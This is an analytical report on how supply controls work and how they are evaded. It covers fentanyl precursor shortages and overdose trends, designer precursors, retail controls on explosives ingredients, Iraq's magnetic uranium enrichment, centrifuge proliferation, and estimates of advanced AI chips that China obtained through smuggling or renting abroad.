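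Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the paper, thinks China may have started earlier without announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, since relations were tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicise any enforcement. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told the newspaper that some firms had left the business after 2023, but that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still "not much trouble".

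The DEA reported in 2025 that Mexican cartels were having difficulty getting some precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign buyers. Vangelov and her co-authors call Chinese action "one plausible explanation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, but say any inference about Chinese policy is speculative. A shortage could have been real even if something other than Chinese action caused it.

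### How much of the fall was supply

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues published the most detailed criticism, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, in September 2026. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity was rising. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl deaths in each region.

| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
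|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl powder purity (national) | +101.6% | −54.7% |
| Death rate, Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Death rate, Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Death rate, South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| Death rate, West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Purity doubled in the first period, yet deaths fell everywhere except in the West. In the second period, purity and deaths fell together. To illustrate that two things can fall together without being connected, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which has a direct pharmacological link to overdoses. Both correlated with deaths more strongly than purity did in the original paper. When the researchers adjusted for trends, these correlations changed sign.

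They also question the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily concentrated its testing on wholesale seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy. That could have exaggerated both the rise in purity and the later fall.

This is a serious problem for the original paper, but it also weakens the critics' test. If changes in sampling produced much of the apparent rise in purity in 2022 and 2023, it proves little that deaths did not rise too. The critics' two periods were only 12 and 15 months long, too short to detect a moderate effect reliably. Even after adjustment, purity and deaths moved together in the Northeast and Midwest during the second period.

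The regional figures show that much of the fall in deaths began too early for a shock in mid-2023 to explain. The Midwest's death rate had dropped by nearly half before national fentanyl purity started to decline. Toronto's opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, while purity there stayed high into early 2024. A shortage better explains the later, steep fall, which was almost the same size in all four American regions.

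Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, tried to measure how much supply contributed to the fall in opioid deaths. Fentanyl's share of illicit drug seizures fell from 28.8% to 23.2% between the peak and autumn 2024, while the opioid death rate halved. Based on how the two had moved together across states, they linked the change in supply to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the total decline.

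That figure probably understates the effect of a shortage. A bag of powder counts as one fentanyl seizure whether it is 25% pure or 11%, so the measure does not capture dilution, the main change that Vangelov and colleagues report. A nationwide shortage would also largely disappear from the estimate, for the same reason that the comparison of state cold-medicine laws could not show a national price rise.

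Urine tests avoid the problem of police sampling. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports lower fentanyl levels in people entering treatment, who may have been buying weaker drugs or taking less.

Several other changes could have reduced deaths. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, became more widely available, and many users switched from injecting to smoking. There may also have been fewer people at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites a survey estimate that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a 2022 model that predicted deaths would peak in 2023. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal suggested that the pandemic may have hastened the deaths of the most vulnerable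 users, leaving fewer people to die afterwards.

A shortage probably contributed to the decline from late 2023, and its effect may well have been large, but nobody has yet produced a trustworthy estimate of how much of the decline it caused.

### Stable shipments, changed routes

NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, examined recorded shipments to Mexico, from January 2020 to April 2026, of chemicals with known uses in drug production. Their total volume stayed broadly stable, whereas one might expect it to have fallen if Chinese controls had cut off the supply of precursors. The routes, the intermediary countries, the companies sending and receiving the goods, and the types of chemicals all changed.

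This looks like large-scale displacement, which total volume alone would not have shown. There could still have been a fentanyl shortage, because the records contain larger quantities of chemicals linked to cocaine and methamphetamine than of fentanyl precursors. If fentanyl precursors made up 5% of the volume, for example, halving their supply would reduce the total by only 2.5%. The records may also omit smuggled and falsely labelled goods.

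Some apparent new routes may not exist. NSDPI found that certain transit hubs were only places where companies had registered, and that the chemicals had probably never passed through them. It recommends checking the Mexican port of entry before concluding that a route has moved. NSDPI's earlier paper, *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), combines shipment records with the locations of drug laboratories and cartel activity to predict where precursors are going, which could help inspectors follow the trade when it moves.

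### Why some supplies recover faster

Giommoni and colleagues conclude that methamphetamine markets recover sooner than those for heroin or cocaine. A methamphetamine producer can switch to other chemicals or methods and set up almost anywhere. Heroin and cocaine come from crops, so production is harder to move, and their producers have fewer substitutes for the chemicals they need.

The explanation makes sense, but the recovery times in the review do not fit it as neatly as its summary suggests.

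| Control | Drug | Reported effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93% | 2 to 5 years |
| US federal law, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36% | 1 to 2 years |
| US federal law, 1989 | Methamphetamine | Purity down 17 points | Began after 3 years |
| US company closure, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions halved | About 18 months |
| US permanganate rule, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100% | Little within 5 to 8 years |
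| Mexican company closure, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Past-month users down 45% | Partial by 2013 |

According to the review, cuts in methamphetamine supply usually lasted between four months and two years, but two of the cases it covers lasted longer. If the disputed permanganate result is excluded, cocaine supply recovered about as quickly as methamphetamine supply. The heroin figure comes from only one study, which covered one law.

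Other events may partly explain even the 1989 results. Reuter and Caulkins note that Colombia and the United States launched an aggressive campaign against cocaine traffickers in the same months, after the assassination of a Colombian presidential candidate. Emergency visits involving heroin and marijuana also fell, which a control on methamphetamine precursors could hardly have caused.

Under the theory, fentanyl supply should have recovered quickly, because the drug is synthetic, like methamphetamine, and producers can use other chemicals and methods. But Maryland Today's *Study*, an article from Vangelov's university, says the decline has already lasted longer than experts expected. Provisional figures put American opioid deaths at 39,931 in 2025, down from 53,772 in 2024. Continued pressure may have slowed the recovery, since China announced in November 2025 that it would require licences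 to export fentanyl precursors to North America. The long decline would also make sense if much of it had little to do with supply.

Market structure probably matters as much as the type of drug. Closing a company that supplies much of the trade leaves many producers looking for a new source at once. How long the shortage lasts depends on whether a rival supplier has spare capacity and whether an alternative production method is ready to use. Supply of the same drug can therefore recover within months after one control but take years after another.

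### What a temporary cut is worth

Reuter and Caulkins criticise studies that report only the largest drop after a control begins. They compare the effect to a spike that gradually decays. Its height shows how hard the control hit, but the benefit depends on the area under the whole curve:

benefit = the sum of harm avoided in each month until recovery

If a control halves hospital admissions at once and they then return steadily to normal over 18 months, the average reduction is 25%, so the control prevents 4.5 months' worth of admissions. A control that cut admissions by only 10% for five years would do more good, preventing six months' worth.

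The same calculation applies to a chip control, where the height is the gap in capability and the length is the time the target takes to catch up. It fits less well here, because overdoses occur every month, while the worst harm from AI might come from a single event. In that case, a delay would help only if the event would otherwise have happened during the delay, or if defenders used the extra time to prepare.

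Companies have to keep records and patients have to put up with restrictions for as long as a precursor control is in force, even after traffickers have adapted, so a rule that is well worth having in its first year may not be in its tenth. Reuter and Caulkins called for rough estimates of both the benefits and the burdens in 2003, but in 2024 Giommoni was still asking for research on the costs to the legal economy.

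Temporary shortages can also have side effects. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that new harms usually cancel the benefits in the long run, and cites Australia's heroin shortage of the early 2000s as one example. Petrova reports that opioid overdose deaths there fell by 60%. Reuter told the magazine that methamphetamine use rose in the immediate aftermath, but that the shortage still brought substantial benefits. Caulkins and Giri, in *Fentanyl at the Gates*, count at least six cases worldwide since the late 1960s in which supply control coincided with a meaningful fall in opioid use and harm.

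Even a partial and temporary cut in the supply of a drug that kills as many people as fentanyl does can save many lives. The United States recorded about 25,000 fewer opioid deaths in 2024 than in 2023. If a shortage caused a tenth of that fall, it saved about 2,500 lives in one year, and if it caused half, it saved more than 12,000. Some of those people will enter treatment or stop using before supply recovers, which is why Vangelov and colleagues urge governments to expand treatment while the shortage lasts.

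## Improvised substitutes for restricted materials

A producer who loses a restricted input can sometimes use a different material or an older method instead. Improvising usually has drawbacks. The product may be worse, as it was when Mexican methamphetamine producers changed methods around 2008. Production may also be slower or smaller, and the search for a replacement may attract attention.

### Chemicals designed to stay off the list

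Drug laws traditionally list each chemical they control. To avoid these controls, producers use designer precursors, which are chemically similar to listed chemicals but are not listed themselves. They have no known legitimate use except in research. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), these substances first appeared around 2010. By 2023 they made up about 90% of the key precursors (the chemicals that supply the core of a drug's molecule) seized in the European Union.

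| Year | Designer precursors seized (tonnes) | Traditional key precursors seized (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

Designer precursors took over less steadily than the Commission's account suggests, since they already made up 80% of seizures in 2012. The EU first listed one of them in late 2013. Seizures of all key precursors then fell from 91 tonnes in 2013 to 15 tonnes in 2014, and stayed below 25 tonnes for two more years.

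The listing may have disrupted supply for a while, but producers may have switched to chemicals that the police did not yet recognise, in which case seizures would have fallen even if production had not. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands alone made 614 tonnes of amphetamine-group drugs in 2017, about five times the amount of amphetamine consumed in the whole EU. Estimates of illegal production are rough, but a gap that large makes a lasting shortage unlikely.

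In 2018 a new designer precursor for amphetamine became common. Producers expected the EU to list it and quickly moved to another. The EU listed both in 2020, and seizures of both declined, but by then producers were preparing the next set. The EU listed further replacements in 2022 and 2023. Listing a chemical can easily take a year because of the required consultations, and the European Commission believes criminals can design a new one in less time.

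Producers lose little by switching, because the substitute requires extra processing but is hard for officials to identify. New designer precursors often have no standard identification number, and officers' testing devices can only identify substances already in their reference library. But once officials recognise such a chemical, a large shipment is hard to explain, because no ordinary business needs it.

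Authorities catch only a small part of the trade in drug precursors. In 2022 they seized between an eighth and a quarter of the key precursors needed to make the amphetamines and ecstasy used in Europe. Europe also exports these drugs, so the seizures were an even smaller share of what producers needed in total.

EU law already had a "catch-all clause" for suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals, but it achieved little. The clause allowed member states to give their authorities powers over such trade but did not require it, and few did. Officials also struggled to find enough evidence when a substance was unlisted. They could stop a shipment from entering or leaving the EU, but the clause gave them no power to seize it, so the owner could try again.

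### Listing whole families

Several governments have responded by controlling groups of related chemicals at once, including some that nobody has yet used to make drugs. The European Commission names the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and, since September 2024, China. Group controls cover the easiest replacements in advance, so producers cannot simply switch to a closely related chemical each time one is restricted.

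In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs applied the idea internationally for the first time, on the recommendation of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties. INCB (2025) reports that the commission listed two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants. The 16 fall into groups of nine and seven, according to a later INCB presentation. Every member of the commission voted for the listings, even though authorities had never encountered most of the newly listed relatives. Those relatives therefore did not meet the treaty's requirement for evidence of use in illicit manufacture.

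International listing matters because a regional ban leaves foreign suppliers free to trade. Two amphetamine precursors remained widely available in Europe after the EU listed them in 2020, and the European Commission attributes this to the lack of international control at the time.

Listing chemicals by family should make substitution harder, but producers can still look for substitutes outside the family. The UN decision covers only the related chemicals it names. Law enforcement chemists told the European Commission that there were hardly any limits to what precursor designers could invent. Broader lists also hinder legitimate science, and some companies reported that restricted access was already making research on new chemicals harder and more expensive. The large European seizures of 2023 came before the UN decision, so they don't show whether the new approach works.

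Governments might do better to focus on the suppliers. Dudley, Dittmar and colleagues found in *The Flow of Precursor Chemicals for Synthetic Drug Production in Mexico* that relatively few companies, mainly in two Chinese provinces, appeared to be producing the precursors. A cook in Mexico can use a new chemical without being able to invent it, because a supplier's chemists develop it once and the supplier sells it to many customers. Action against the supplier could therefore affect many laboratories at once, as the company closures of 1995 and 2007 did, even if the chemicals keep changing.

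### Homemade explosives

A drug producer needs a steady supply of ingredients, while a bomber may need enough for only one attack. Most chemicals that can be misused to make explosives also have ordinary uses, and shops and websites sell them to the public.

A US National Academies committee concluded in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) that controlling a single chemical does not work, because attackers turn to another. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals case by case, the Provisional Irish Republican Army switched to others, changed its tactics and caused as much damage as before. The committee therefore recommended controlling several chemicals together. It ranked 28 by priority and warned that those lower down could become more important at any time.

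This is similar to the reasoning behind family listing, but controls on explosives ingredients have the additional problem that they do nothing about commercially made products. Most explosives incidents in the United States involve such products, perhaps because people can buy them legally. Attackers can also switch from explosives to knives, guns or vehicles. If the other weapon would kill fewer people, the control has still reduced the harm, though a vehicle driven into a crowd can be as deadly as a bomb.

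The National Academies committee found the largest gap in retail sales, especially online. Federal rules focused on manufacturing, imports and bulk distribution, while the public could often buy small amounts with little oversight. Online sellers could not see how customers behaved, and nobody could easily connect purchases from different shops. The committee compared a ban on sales to the public, a licence to buy, a register of purchases, and voluntary or compulsory measures such as staff training and the reporting of suspicious orders. It did not recommend any of them outright, because each one's drawbacks might outweigh its benefits.

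Early evidence from European countries that used bans, licences and registers suggested that these controls reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents. Businesses and lawful users also reported some adverse effects. In February 2021, EU Regulation 2019/1148 replaced those rules. It generally bars the public from buying the most sensitive chemicals above set concentrations without a licence from a member state. It also extends duties to online marketplaces and requires businesses to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

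A smaller retail market does not prove that there are fewer attacks. Bombings are too rare for the month-by-month comparison that economists made with American methamphetamine laboratories. If a country has one serious attack every few years, even a law that prevents half of them would take decades to show a clear effect. Nobody can count the would-be attackers who gave up because they couldn't get the materials they wanted.

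Past cases show that improvisation is unreliable and that buying materials can expose an attacker. Homemade bombs killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005, but two weeks later another group's homemade bombs failed to detonate properly. In 2011 the FBI arrested a student in Texas after a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order. Such a report helps even when the buyer could have found a different ingredient, because it identifies the buyer to the police. A control can therefore prevent an attack without making materials scarce, as long as sellers know what to look for and the buyer doesn't switch to a material they don't monitor.

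### Iraq's return to an obsolete method

States have far more money and time than a bomber, but they attempt much harder projects. To make a nuclear weapon from uranium, a state has to enrich it, raising the proportion of the rare form that sustains a nuclear explosion. Exporting countries restrict much of the equipment for this. In the 1980s Iraq tried to avoid these restrictions by reviving a method from the Second World War.

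*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) draws on the inspections that Albright took part in after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and Iraq soon found that it could not buy another. It then compared several enrichment methods and chose electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets. The United States had made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and later declassified much of the technology.

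Iraq's experts thought gas centrifuges, the more modern option, were too difficult at the time. The old method was well documented and suited inexperienced engineers, and its main equipment was not on international control lists. However, it was expensive, needed a lot of labour and required long research before production could begin.

Foreign governments did not expect this choice. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes a general but mistaken belief that no country would use such an outdated method for a bomb, and that satellites would reveal a project that was so large and used so much electricity. According to *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 case study from the Institute for Science and International Security, the outside world learned of the programme only after the war, even though Iraq had bought a wide range of goods from foreign companies.

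The need for secrecy also limited Iraq's programme. Iraq settled for a lower grade of one material to avoid needing export permits, and it built some equipment itself because large orders might have raised suspicion. Although it had replaced the controlled equipment, it could not do without foreign industry as a whole. The programme still depended on imports in 1990 and would have needed more of them to continue.

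The results were poor. Iraq chose this method in 1981 but signed the contract for its first production plant only in 1987. The plant was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In the plant's best month, the installed machines produced about 5% of what their designers had planned, and Iraq was short of trained staff. By the time bombing stopped the work in January 1991, the method had produced virtually no highly enriched uranium. The whole enrichment effort, which included at least four other methods, had cost more than $1 billion.

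Albright judged that Iraq could have solved the technical problems with enough time and money. He thought it highly unlikely that the plant could have produced its first planned batch of weapon-grade uranium before 1992 or 1993, and expected the batch to take at least a year or two longer. If the substitute had worked at all, it would therefore have done so more than a decade after Iraq chose it.

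It is harder to say how much of that delay export controls caused. They made the old method more attractive, but Iraq also rejected centrifuges because of its own technical limitations, and the programme's lead scientist had a background in magnets and accelerators. The later centrifuge programme suggests how much outside help mattered. Iraq began it in 1987, and German experts gave extensive assistance from 1988. Within about three years it had become one of Iraq's two most successful enrichment programmes, though it was still a few years away from an operating plant. Controls that kept those experts away might have slowed Iraq more than the controls on equipment did.

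After invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to divert highly enriched uranium for a bomb within six months. Iraq already held the uranium as reactor fuel, under international safeguards. That effort, too, was several months behind when the bombing began, but it shows how useful a stock of finished material can be to someone who cannot make it.

### Could most states build centrifuges?

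R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nuclear weapons technology has become too easy for export controls to contain. His argument concerns the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium. He believes nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. A secret centrifuge plant is also extremely hard to detect.

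Kemp bases this on the history of about 20 national programmes and on formerly secret American and British government studies. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. They concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing improved around the world while the requirements for a basic centrifuge stayed the same.

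Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news account of the paper, reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 out of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help, so a majority succeeded by either count.

By the early 1960s, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors thought that determined countries could secretly build centrifuge plants but would face complex technical problems, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

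Other sources give foreign suppliers a much larger role. A Carnegie (2010) event with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on the nuclear trade, started from the premise that states rarely develop weapons programmes without help from other governments, companies or smuggling networks. *Preventing Illegal Exports* reports that how much help states needed varied widely with their technical level and chosen method, but that enrichment generally required more foreign assistance than separating plutonium. If states do depend on this assistance, cutting it off should cause real delay.

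The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kemp asks what a state could do without imports, while his opponents point to what states seeking weapons have done. A state that could manage alone may still buy abroad because it is quicker, so its purchases do not prove that it needed imports. But Kemp's examples of independent builders include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence about what a poorer country with few engineers could do. Kemp maintains, however, that many or most developing countries could now find the necessary resources.

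Kemp and the defenders of export controls partly agree about delay. Defenders mostly argue that higher costs and repeated setbacks give diplomacy more time. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that Kemp expects controls to slow states down by making them develop the technology at home and solve the problems that arise. According to Nextgov, Kemp also thinks that controls limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb.

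He names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions, which could not run a research programme. Technology controls could make that weakness worse, so they may delay a badly organised state by years but a competent one very little.

A record of states that tried also leaves out those that decided not to. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* makes this point about American sanctions, which penalise states rather than restrict their access to equipment. Since the late 1970s, these sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred vulnerable states from starting them. The states that go ahead are therefore the ones that sanctions were least likely to stop. Export controls could have a similar effect if leaders expect a long and expensive struggle, but evidence about sanctions cannot establish that.

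Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons, such as fear of an enemy or a desire for status. The small number of nuclear powers partly supports him. If many countries could enrich uranium but few have built a bomb, something besides technology must be stopping most of them.

### When improvisation succeeds

Four things largely explain why drug producers adapted so much faster than Iraq: how much worse the substitute was, whether they needed it on a large scale, whether the necessary skill was scarce, and whether looking for it exposed them.

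| Substitute | How much worse | Scale needed | Skill | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer drug precursors | Slightly | Large | Suppliers provide it | Low until officials recognise the chemical |
| Homemade explosives | Often unreliable | Small | Needed for reliability | Depends on alert sellers |
| Iraq's magnetic enrichment | Much worse | Large | Scarce | Low, because nobody expected it |
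| Basic centrifuges | Slower than advanced ones | Moderate | Disputed | Low |

A poor substitute is a bigger problem for users who need a lot of it. At 5% of planned output, Iraq's machines would have needed 20 years to do one year's work, whereas a bomber needs an unreliable explosive to work only once. A control can therefore seriously obstruct a government programme while barely inconveniencing a small group. Similarly, slightly worse chips add a large cost for a developer training a leading AI model but are a minor nuisance for someone running a single copy.

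Scarce skill slows people down only if they have to develop it themselves. Drug producers buy a ready-made chemical instead of learning to make it, and Iraq's centrifuge programme improved when it found experienced Germans. Controls on materials are therefore weaker when experts or specialist suppliers remain available.

The chance of being caught depends on what the authorities are watching for. Customs officers had lists of known precursors, and intelligence agencies expected Iraq to choose a modern method, so both missed the substitute. A narrow control can make a dangerous activity harder to detect by pushing it from a familiar input to an unfamiliar one. Requiring sellers to report suspicious orders reduces this problem, because a seller can notice an odd customer without knowing exactly what the customer is making.

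Substitutes also tend to improve. The basic centrifuge has not changed since the 1960s, and each decade more countries became able to build it. Chips differ in one respect, because the best ones keep improving and makers of substitutes have to keep catching up. This helps a government that wants to keep a rival behind, but it helps much less against a fixed level of danger, such as a model good enough to help someone design a pathogen, because a substitute only has to reach the level needed for that model.

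## Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers don't need substitutes for advanced Nvidia chips if they can still get access to them. Since the controls began, they have had two main ways to get access. Smugglers have brought chips into China in breach of American rules, and data centres in other countries have rented chips to Chinese customers, which was generally legal until November 2026. Nvidia does not record either kind of chip as a sale to China, so a fall in those sales is weak evidence of how much compute Chinese companies have lost.

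### Cases on the public record

The smallest figures come from C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. It counted only chips named in documents. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty shipments, worth about $13.4 million, also passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the trade, since few smuggled chips are documented so clearly.

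Prosecutors and journalists have alleged far more. The research group Epoch AI collected their allegations from 2024 and 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026), leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, with the processing capacity of roughly 282,000 H100s. The cases of the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that capacity.

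Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But the list also leaves out undiscovered schemes, and it can grow when more people investigate, even if smuggling hasn't increased.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated the true total in two ways. One model starts with diversion, meaning chips that leave lawful supply chains for smugglers. In simplified form, it works like this:

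total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI reduced all the alleged figures by about a fifth to allow for false or exaggerated reports. It then adjusted individual cases separately, assuming, for example, that Super Micro servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion had gone to China and that the Megaspeed figure could be as low as zero. It estimated the share of smuggling detected at a median of about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the top of the range at 60%). The resulting estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

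The estimate depends most on the detection rate. If the total is 530,000 H100-equivalents and investigators have detected a quarter of them, then the known cases account for about 130,000 that reached China, less than half the number that prosecutors and journalists allege. If investigators had detected 10% of the trade, the same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if they had detected 80%, about 160,000.

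Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals through the records. That is reasonable, but the American authorities had few people looking for smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. BIS had an annual enforcement budget of $55 million for all its export controls.

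The second model starts with resale inside China, where selling smuggled chips is not a crime and vendors advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in 2024, which it assumed was 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sold a year, which it assumed was between about 200 and 12,000. It also estimated that 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because both the number of vendors and their sales are uncertain.

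Epoch AI then combined the two models, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The resulting median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either model's own, partly because averaging smooths out extremes. It may understate the uncertainty, since both models rely on press investigations and could err in the same direction.

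At 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute in China and about 3% of the world's. Their share of China's compute would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

### How the estimates compare

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents.

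| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, based on CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Much of the gap between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the processing capacity of an H100. The estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000.

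The estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates can also change substantially when a single smuggling case comes to light. News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, which is near the top of Epoch AI's interval, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

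Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports by the country where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. When a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China therefore counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. The value of the servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending. This category includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, so the gap does not measure smuggling directly. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are that expensive. The firm's total also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check.

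Smugglers have therefore very likely moved hundreds of thousands of chips. The total could be closer to 300,000 or to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, depending mostly on how much of the trade investigators have missed.

### Renting chips abroad

From October 2023, American rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying advanced chips anywhere in the world without a licence. But these companies could generally rent the same chips in another country, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

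Enforcement against smuggling may have made renting more popular. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop, people in the industry said smuggling had become harder, partly because of American pressure. That pushed Chinese companies to take their data to places such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East and use American chips there. The report's evidence for this displacement from smuggling to renting comes from interviews, not figures.

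Rented chips are even harder to count than smuggled ones. ChinaTalk added up known projects, of which the largest was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It then applied a multiplier for projects that nobody had discovered. It asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. The result was the largest of the four sources of Chinese compute:

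| Source | Median H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Erich Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, reached a similar conclusion in November. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), he writes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's medians put their combined share at 52%. If the other two sources stay the same, the share falls to 37% at the low end of both ranges and rises to 70% at the high end. "Almost half" is a sensible central guess, but the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

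Smuggled and rented chips can make up a large share of China's compute while offsetting only a small share of what the controls blocked. The offset share depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 3 million H100-equivalents from abroad, about 15% of the world's stock, but legally imported only 460,000. Smuggling and renting would then have offset about 58% of the shortfall. If the companies would have bought 6 million, the offset would have been only 27%. Nobody knows how many they would have bought, and some would have rented chips abroad even without controls.

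The delay in sending data over long distances is probably not a major obstacle to Chinese developers using rented chips for large-scale training. Training mainly needs fast links between chips in the same building, and developers can move their data there in advance. ChinaTalk gives more weight to the delay and doubts that developers can use rented chips this way. Smuggled chips, by contrast, will not be repaired by Nvidia, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

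For a government, the most important difference is that it can still cut off access to rented chips, because their owner has a business to protect and may need more American hardware. A chip already in China is out of reach for its whole working life. But the government has to know who is renting before it can cut them off. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were still mapping these arrangements in August 2026, almost four years after the first chip controls.

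### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks had entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

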